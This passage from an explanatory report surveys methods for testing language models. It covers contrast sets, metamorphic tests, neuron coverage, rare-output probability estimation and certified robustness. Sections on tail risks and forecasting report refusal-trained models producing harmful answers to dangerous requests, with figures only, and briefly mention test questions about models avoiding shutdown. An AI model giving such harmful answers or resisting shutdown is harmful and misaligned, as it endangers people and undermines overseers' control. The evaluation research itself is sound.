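One of the ten tasks was parsing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". In the edited sentence, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". A parser that always chose "talks" would get half of the sentences right but would never be consistent, because it would get one sentence in each pair wrong.

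The parser linked the phrase to the correct word in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its errors were unrelated, it would get both the original and edited sentences right in about 30% of the sets, but it did so in only 17.3%. This fits the researchers' explanation that the parser had a fixed preference for one of the two words and mostly ignored the content of the phrase. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard collection of newspaper text.

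In all ten tasks, the models scored 4.6 to 25.7 percentage points lower on the edited items. The edited items might have been harder, so the researchers answered some themselves in four of the tasks. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same four tasks fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples need roughly a week of expert work. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by watching a model fail, because the set would reflect that model's peculiarities. They also stress that a contrast set can show that a model has learned a wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, since nobody can write every possible variation.

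### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input is altered in a known way. CheckList's invariance and directional tests are of this kind. If f is the model and x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, for example, the test is

f(x₂) = f(x₁).

The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, so any text can serve as test material.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier research. They applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all from 2023 or 2024, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Rates for individual rules ranged from 0 to 80%. The highest was for a rule about naming the relation between two people or things. Under this rule,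 swapping the two should reverse the answer if the relation runs one way, as "son" does.

Many of these failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real. If the same share of all the failures were real, the real failure rate would be about 11%. However, they sampled each combination of model, task and rule equally, so the overall share could differ. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, between 0 and 70% of the reported failures were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task.

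The most common cause was a faulty edit. One program that added spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about the capital of Chile hard for anyone to understand. In other cases, the software compared the outputs incorrectly. "Son" and "successor" both correctly describe how Charles II was related to Charles I, but the software could count them as contradictory.

Repeating a test does not remove false alarms caused by faulty edits, because the edited text is the same each time. The researchers ran every failed test nine more times, and 28% failed all ten times. In the hand-checked sample, the share was 21% for real failures and 46% for these false alarms.

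A model can also pass a test by being consistently wrong. In about 27% of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but it still obeyed the rule. A model that relies on a shortcut will often give the same wrong answer to a paraphrase. The low-sensitivity bias described earlier could have the same effect, since a model passes an invariance test by keeping its answer. It is therefore important to also test rules that require the answer to change. When the edit added a negation that should have changed the answer, the models failed 27% of the tests.

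When a language model fails a test, the failure does not show what to repair. A failed test in ordinary software points to a place in the code, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the cause in a language model may lie among billions of parameters.

### A small suite for one construction

Researchers can combine these methods to test a single rare construction. In "Had the guard locked the gate, the dog would have stayed inside", the verb "had" comes first and replaces "if". This word order is much less common than a clause with "if", and a model might take the sentence to mean that the guard had locked the gate.

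The tester first chooses one property, here whether the model correctly identifies what the guard did. The question is always "According to the sentence, did the guard lock the gate?" Each scene appears with and without "not", so that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often.

| Sentence type | Without "not" | Answer | With "not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare construction | Had the guard locked the gate, the dog would have stayed inside | No | Had the guard not locked the gate, the dog would have escaped | Yes |
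| Plain control | If the guard had locked the gate, the dog would have stayed inside | No | If the guard had not locked the gate, the dog would have escaped | Yes |
| Statement | The guard had locked the gate, so the dog stayed inside | Yes | The guard had not locked the gate, so the dog escaped | No |

The plain control has the same meaning and answer, so a lower score on the rare construction must come from the word order. Without the statements, a program could score 100% by answering "yes" whenever it sees "not", but this rule gets every statement wrong. Linzen likewise recommends comparing a model with a simple program that can't represent syntax.

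Next, the tester varies the words. A program can't combine actions and outcomes freely, because the outcome has to suit the action, so the tester could write 25 scenes by hand and use four different people in each, such as a guard, a farmer, a neighbour and a caretaker. Common words are best, because rare words and glitch tokens could cause errors of their own. The conditional clause can also come last, as in "The dog would have stayed inside had the guard locked the gate". These variations give 400 sentences with the rare construction, 400 plain controls and 200 statements.

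Native speakers then answer the same questions. A conditional sentence suggests that the guard left the gate unlocked but doesn't strictly state it, so people may disagree about some scenes. The tester removes those scenes before testing any model. This avoids the doubtful answer keys that affected the comprehension tests described earlier.

Finally, the tester scores each category separately. Suppose a model gets 97% of the plain controls right but 84% of the sentences with the rare construction, which fall into four categories depending on the position of the clause and the presence of "not". If the scores for these categories are 97%, 95%, 94% and 50%, almost all of the drop comes from the last one. The tester can also pair sentences that differ only in "not", as in a contrast set, and count how often the model gets both right. A model that always answers "no" gets half of the sentences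 right but no complete pairs.

The 1,000 sentences come from only 25 scenes, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would. This matters when a model passes them all and the tester wants to calculate how high its true failure rate could still be.

### Neuron coverage

Software developers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A line that never runs could contain an unnoticed fault. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks with a measure called neuron coverage:

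coverage = units whose output exceeds t in at least one test / all units,

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. In three networks for recognising handwritten digits, the 10,000 images of a standard test set activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-unit network in which the same test covers 67% of the units at a threshold of 0 but 17% at 0.75.

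Full coverage also doesn't mean a network is correct. With the first formula for negation in the introduction, "not good" and "not bad" together activate both ReLU units, and the network classifies both phrases correctly, but it gets "not not good" wrong. The error comes from how strongly one unit responds to a new combination, which a count of active units doesn't measure.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that classify images or steer cars. They altered the images to fool the networks and, in some cases, also to raise coverage, the share of a network's units that the images activate. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding faults in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

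*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier, more favourable results. Researchers had searched for inputs that both increased coverage and fooled the network, and they probably found the faults by looking for misleading inputs rather than by increasing coverage.

Newer measures have problems too. One uses the variance of each unit's outputs, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower its value. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

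Most of this evidence comes from image models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes neuron coverage as largely unexplored for transformer language models.

### Machine-written tests and public tests

Language models can write test sentences much faster than people. CheckList used RoBERTa to suggest words for templates. For "I really ___ the flight", it proposed "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorted them into positive and negative. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write paraphrases. They also tested Hermes 2, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

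A model that writes freely tends to produce probable text. Even if it matched the frequencies in its training text exactly, a construction with a frequency of 0.02% would appear about twice in 10,000 sentences. Choosing the most probable words would probably make it rarer. Not every rare pattern becomes rarer, since machine-written news contains some patterns more often than the New York Times does, as mentioned earlier. Neither CheckList nor the study by Cho and colleagues measured how well machine-written tests cover rare constructions.

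Asking for the construction by name solves only part of the problem. A model that misunderstands "let alone" may write good sentences with it but put wrong answers in the answer key. Gardner and colleagues similarly argue that making edits that change the correct answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. It is safer for a person to set the construction and the answer in a template and let a model suggest only the words.

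Published tests can also end up in a model's training data. Cho and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered heavily garbled questions surprisingly well, and they think the models had probably seen the original data in training. A high score on a public test may therefore reflect memory, but a failure is still informative. Templates make it easy to produce new sentences, but a model trained on the old ones may have learned the pattern of the test, so a developer also needs templates that have never been public.

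### Fixes that do not carry over

Once a test has exposed a weakness, developers can add similar examples to the training data. In *The King is Naked* (2021), La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tried this with small networks trained to classify film reviews. The networks were about 90% accurate on ordinary reviews but close to or below chance on template sentences with negation, mixed opinions or sarcasm. The researchers then added training examples of one phenomenon at a time. The table shows average percentage accuracy on that phenomenon before and after the addition, over 20 networks of each type.

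| Network type | Negation | Mixed opinions | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40.3 → 40.6 | 47.1 → 49.1 | 51.4 → 53.0 |
| Convolutional | 40.3 → 42.5 | 49.9 → 52.7 | 46.8 → 46.8 |
| LSTM | 47.7 → 63.9 | 51.1 → 63.6 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Self-attention | 47.9 → 59.5 | 54.9 → 56.2 | 52.4 → 62.4 |

The same kind of fix helped LSTMs with negation but made them worse at sarcasm, while attention networks improved at both. Repeating the added examples 500 times had no effect, 750 times helped some networks, and 1,000 times or more did harm. In a separate comparison, training on negation raised accuracy on new negated sentences from 49.2% to 54.9% but lowered it on ordinary reviews from 90.4% to 88.4%.

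La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested networks trained to keep their answer when the word vectors change slightly, a common way of making models more robust. This training did not reliably help with any of the three phenomena. For fully connected networks, accuracy on mixed opinions fell from 47.1% to less than 30%.

BERT did much better, with 79.3% on negation, although its accuracy on ordinary reviews was no higher. When the researchers used fewer of its layers, accuracy depended strongly on depth for ordinary reviews but only a little for negation, and it showed no clear relation to depth for mixed opinions and sarcasm. A very deep LSTM without BERT's pretraining reached only 57.9% on negation. The researchers suspect that pretraining on large amounts of text mattered much more than depth, although the two models also differ in other ways.

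## Predicting and bounding failures that no test has found

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose that a model passes all n items of a test suite, and that its true failure rate on such items is p. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 300 items the limit is about 1%, because a model that fails 1% of items would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

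The rule assumes that the items are independent. The suite for "Had the guard locked the gate" in the previous section had 1,000 sentences but only 25 scenes. If all the sentences were independent, a perfect score would put the limit at 0.3%. If the model's success depended entirely on the scene, the suite would in effect contain 25 tests, and the limit would be 11%.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A rare construction appears in so few random sentences that 300 correct answers on them would be almost no evidence of how the model handles it. A perfect score on 300 examples of the construction itself would rule out a failure rate above about 1% for that construction, but not for any other.

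Showing that a failure is very rare takes an impractical number of tests. A developer needs three million tests without the failure to show that it occurs less than once in a million inputs. Such rare failures matter because people use these models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

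### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

When a failure's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no failures, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that can distinguish such probabilities.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's first choice. For each model and kind of input, the researchers ran the model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each token was the first choice, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

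The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different source that produces the event more often, then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the original probability of an input x and R(x) its probability under the new source, then

probability of the event = average of [P(x)/R(x)] × F(x) over inputs from the new source,

where F(x) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a model fails only when two particular words occur together, and that each has a probability of 1/1,000. The failure then has a probability of one in a million. If the new source uses each of these words half the time, a quarter of its inputs cause the failure. Each of these gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, and a quarter of that is again one in a million.

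Wu and Hilton used gradients to find words that make the target token more likely. One version chose the word at each position separately, and the other changed one word at a time in a random walk, so it could find words that work only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think that larger models are harder to approximate by linear formulas and respond more to interactions between tokens. All three models used vectors of the same length but had different numbers of layers, so the result is some evidence that depth makes a simple linear search less effective.

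Unlike importance sampling, the second approach, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not have to find inputs that cause the event. It records the model's final vector for a sample of ordinary inputs, splits each vector into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 vectors give 4.3 billion combinations. If the target token gets the highest logit only when each part takes a value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the event may never appear in the sample, but the combinations give an estimated probability of about 10⁻⁸. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent.

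To compare an estimate e with the true probability t, Wu and Hilton used the loss

D = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. By this measure, importance sampling did better than QLD. Both did better than naive sampling, which would almost never have found an example.

The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, as many were, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those probabilities outside an experiment. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens.

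Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that estimates the probability in stages. Each stage keeps the internal vectors that bring the target token within a set distance of the highest score, discards the rest and makes varied copies of those it kept. The distance shrinks from one stage to the next. If one in ten vectors succeeds at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did best for two of the three models and tied with QLD for the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The staged method also assumes a particular distribution of internal vectors. Where this did not fit, most visibly for hexadecimal input, some estimates were far too low.

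These experiments used strings of unrelated tokens and examined only the next token. To estimate how often a model misreads a rare construction, a developer would also need a program that generates sentences with the construction and another that checks the model's answers.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Chat programs usually sample their words at random, so a prompt that gets a good answer once may get a bad one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

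| Model | One answer, always taking the most probable token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Sampling one answer per prompt misses rare failures, but the figures in the second column may be too high because an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have failed at least once.

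Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 answers. They added a vector to the model's internal states that made harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original. The results matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

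Liu and colleagues' method does not need an altered model. It uses the original model to write many texts in parallel, pausing at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies texts in small groups and drops some from large ones. For example, if a group with a total weight of 0.01 contains one text, ten copies of it get a weight of 0.001 each. Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is correct on average however the method sorts the texts.

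A single run of the method can be far off even when the average over many runs is accurate. In one test, a very small story-writing model had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ of producing a toxic story. With 14,336 texts per run, one of the best versions of the method gave an average of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the average estimate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of texts would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ and found no toxic stories in 84% of runs. The new method returned zero in 2.9% of runs, but in 91.2% when Liu and colleagues sorted the texts at random.

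*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also tests the effect of widening the definition of a failure after sampling. For another prompt, estimates from two methods that search for one kind of output were about 60% off under the widest definition, while the best versions of the new method were off by 1 to 2%. This matters for unusual inputs because a search aimed at a known failure can miss others. The paper describes the whole field as still in its infancy.

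### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

A developer may have 1,000 test prompts but expect 100,000 from users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of the 100,000 will be from the worst of the 1,000. They first measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that it produces a given behaviour, and convert it to a score:

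ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions

ln(1/n) ≈ aQ(n) + b

when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75, and the last two rows are forecasts.

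| One prompt in | log₁₀ of its elicitation probability | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.021 |

The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

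They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger samples improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method was also more accurate when the probabilities were larger. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, the average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

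Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. Their method also assumes that the ten worst prompts in the sample are typical of worse ones to come. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a glitch token that almost always causes a failure. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores reflect other kinds of failure and the line fitted to them could be far too low.

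### Can people tell which questions a model will get wrong?

People often judge a model by how hard a question seems to them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks such as sorting a list. With help from human participants, the researchers rated each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it.

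The models gave fewer correct answers to questions that people expected to be harder, so human expectations had predictive value. But in almost every task the models failed on some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions in any task. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Science was the only task with a range of easy questions on which it made almost no errors.

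A model may also fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =". Models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to such differences in wording, but some variation remained at every level of difficulty. They also declined to answer much less often than the original models and gave more wrong answers instead. In a second study, people who checked the models' answers reliably noticed errors only for easy additions and a range of anagrams.

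The error rates are out of date because the study's newest models were from 2023 and it left out models with advanced reasoning. How hard a sentence is for people can also overstate how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 did far better than people on the sentences with two embedded clauses described earlier.

People also draw conclusions from a model's earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed participants how a model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly, collecting 18,972 judgements. For most random pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's expectations. The researchers then trained BERT to predict these expectations and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models.

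Suppose that y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and that b is the person's estimate of the chance that it will. Each pair of questions scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The weight α is higher for people who need more certainty before they rely on a model. It is 1 for a person who requires a 50% chance of a correct answer and 99 for one who requires 99%. The researchers rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1, and the table shows the rescaled score for three of the models.

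| Chance of a correct answer that the person requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at 50% and lowest at 99%, where the score depends almost entirely on whether people expected the model's errors. People were therefore slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's errors than those of weaker models, although the differences are small and the expectations are BERT's predictions after a single answer. In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question.

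### Programs that predict success

An assessor is a program that predicts whether a model will succeed on an item before the model has seen it. *PredictaBoard* (2025) provides models' results on individual benchmark items, so researchers can train assessors and test them on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of item. It evaluates a model and an assessor as a pair, so a developer can improve the result by making the model itself more predictable.

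*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses an assessor that predicts a model's performance on an item from the abilities the item requires. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same scales, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 5 how much each item requires abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and verbal comprehension. The assessor learns which combinations of requirements a model can handle. *General Scales* reports that it predicts performance well on new items, including those from new tasks and benchmarks.

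An assessor could have high average accuracy and still miss failures on rare constructions, for the same reason that a benchmark average hides them. *Scales++* lists 16 abilities, none of which concerns how rare a sentence's grammar is. "Had the guard locked the gate" and "If the guard had locked the gate" would probably get the same ratings, so the assessor would make the same prediction for both. A researcher could test an assessor for this weakness by applying it to matched pairs like those in the previous section.

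### Interval bounds

A proof can cover every input in a set, including those that nobody has tried. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value that each input number can take. It uses these to calculate lower and upper bounds for each number in the first layer, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the lower bound on the right answer's score is above the upper bound on every other answer's score, the model gives the right answer for every input in the set.

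The weakness of the method is that it treats each number separately. Take the function

f(x) = 2(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) − 1

for x between −1 and 1. Only one of the two ReLU units can be above zero at a time, so their sum is at most 1, and f(x) also lies between −1 and 1. Feeding the output back into f any number of times therefore never takes it outside this range.

Interval bounds ignore the connection between the two units. Each unit can reach 1, so the method allows a sum of 2, which gives an upper bound of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. In the second round, the method allows values up to 3 for the first unit and 1 for the second, which gives 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. After L rounds, the upper bound is 2^(L+1) − 1.

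| Rounds | True maximum | Computed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 63 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,047 |

Depth can quickly make a computed bound too loose to be useful, even when the bound is correct and the network's output stays within narrow limits. Recording that the two units are never active together would give the true maximum at every depth, but tracking all such relationships in a large network takes far more computation.

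The output of f is still irregular within its limits. Each round doubles the number of linear regions, as in the sawtooth example, so two nearby inputs can produce outputs that are far apart after ten rounds. Knowing the range of f is therefore not enough to predict its exact output.

### Averages instead of bounds

Some questions about f are easy to answer at any depth. If x is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so is f(x), and so is the output after any number of rounds. The chance that the output exceeds 0.99 is therefore 0.5%, however many regions there are.

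*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ReLU networks with random weights. The method calculates the means, variances and other statistics of the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before, without running any inputs through the network.

For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a wider network could have more layers before the method fails.

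The method was especially useful for rare outputs. In networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and had a typical error below 30% for probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would do worse than always guessing zero. But Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. They leave open the problem of trained networks, whose weights contain structure that the statistics may miss.

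### Word substitutions

Proofs are most useful when there are too many variations to test. If each word in a 100-word review can be replaced by any of five synonyms, the review has 6¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁷⁸. To apply interval bounds, a researcher finds the lowest and highest value of each embedding number among a word and its synonyms. If "good" had the embedding (0.8, 0.3) and "great" had (0.9, 0.1), the first number would range from 0.8 to 0.9 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. These ranges also include vectors that belong to no word, so the proof covers more than it needs to.

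Two studies from 2019 used this approach for text classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* found that the bounds became much tighter when the network was trained to keep its worst-case error low. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* covered character changes as well as synonyms, and its classifiers remained about as accurate on ordinary text. Both studies had to train a network for the purpose, so neither provides a proof for an existing model.

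Interval bounds worked for shallow networks, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a result with them even for BERT, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The bounds failed because they grow exponentially with depth, as they do for f.

Other methods classify many random variations of a text and take a majority vote. Their proofs do not rely on the network's internals, so depth does not loosen them. Suppose that 90% of a review's variations are classified as positive. If an altered review shares at least 80% of its variations with the original, at least 70% of its own variations must also be classified as positive, so the vote stays the same. This guarantee covers the vote, not a single run of the model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that such methods can be used with any model.

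*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a system that provably classifies correctly 76.45% of test film reviews from IMDB and 90.58% of test reviews from Yelp, whichever permitted synonyms an attacker substitutes. Such guarantees can reduce accuracy on unaltered text, which fell from 96% to 82% as researchers increased the robustness of SAFER, an earlier method of this kind.

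All these results are for classifiers that choose from a few labels. A chatbot can word the same correct answer in many ways, so a proof would also need an exact definition of which answers count as correct.

### Why changes of syntax are hard to certify

A proof needs an exact description of the permitted changes. For synonyms, a researcher can write a list for each word, and the rest of the sentence stays in place. A change of syntax moves words and often adds or removes some. Compare these two openings, which have the same meaning:

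| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "if" | If | the | guard | had | locked | the | gate |
| Without "if" | Had | the | guard | locked | the | gate | |

If a researcher allowed either word at each position, the permitted set would include "If the guard locked the gate", which leaves open whether the guard locked it. The other two sentences suggest that he did not. A correct model should therefore treat "If the guard locked the gate" differently from the other two, so a proof that the answer never changes would either be impossible or certify a mistake.

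Replacing a word with a synonym can cause a milder form of this problem in language models, because the tokenizer may split the two words into different numbers of tokens and so shift the position of every later token.

A researcher could instead list complete sentences, such as the two versions above, but a list short enough to write down is usually short enough to test directly, which makes a proof unnecessary. A proof would be useful for a rule such as "any sentence with 'if' and 'had' keeps its meaning when 'had' moves to the front", but the researcher would have to state exactly when the rule holds. For example, it fails for "She asked if the guard had locked the gate", where "if" means "whether" and "She asked had the guard locked the gate" is at best a dialect form.
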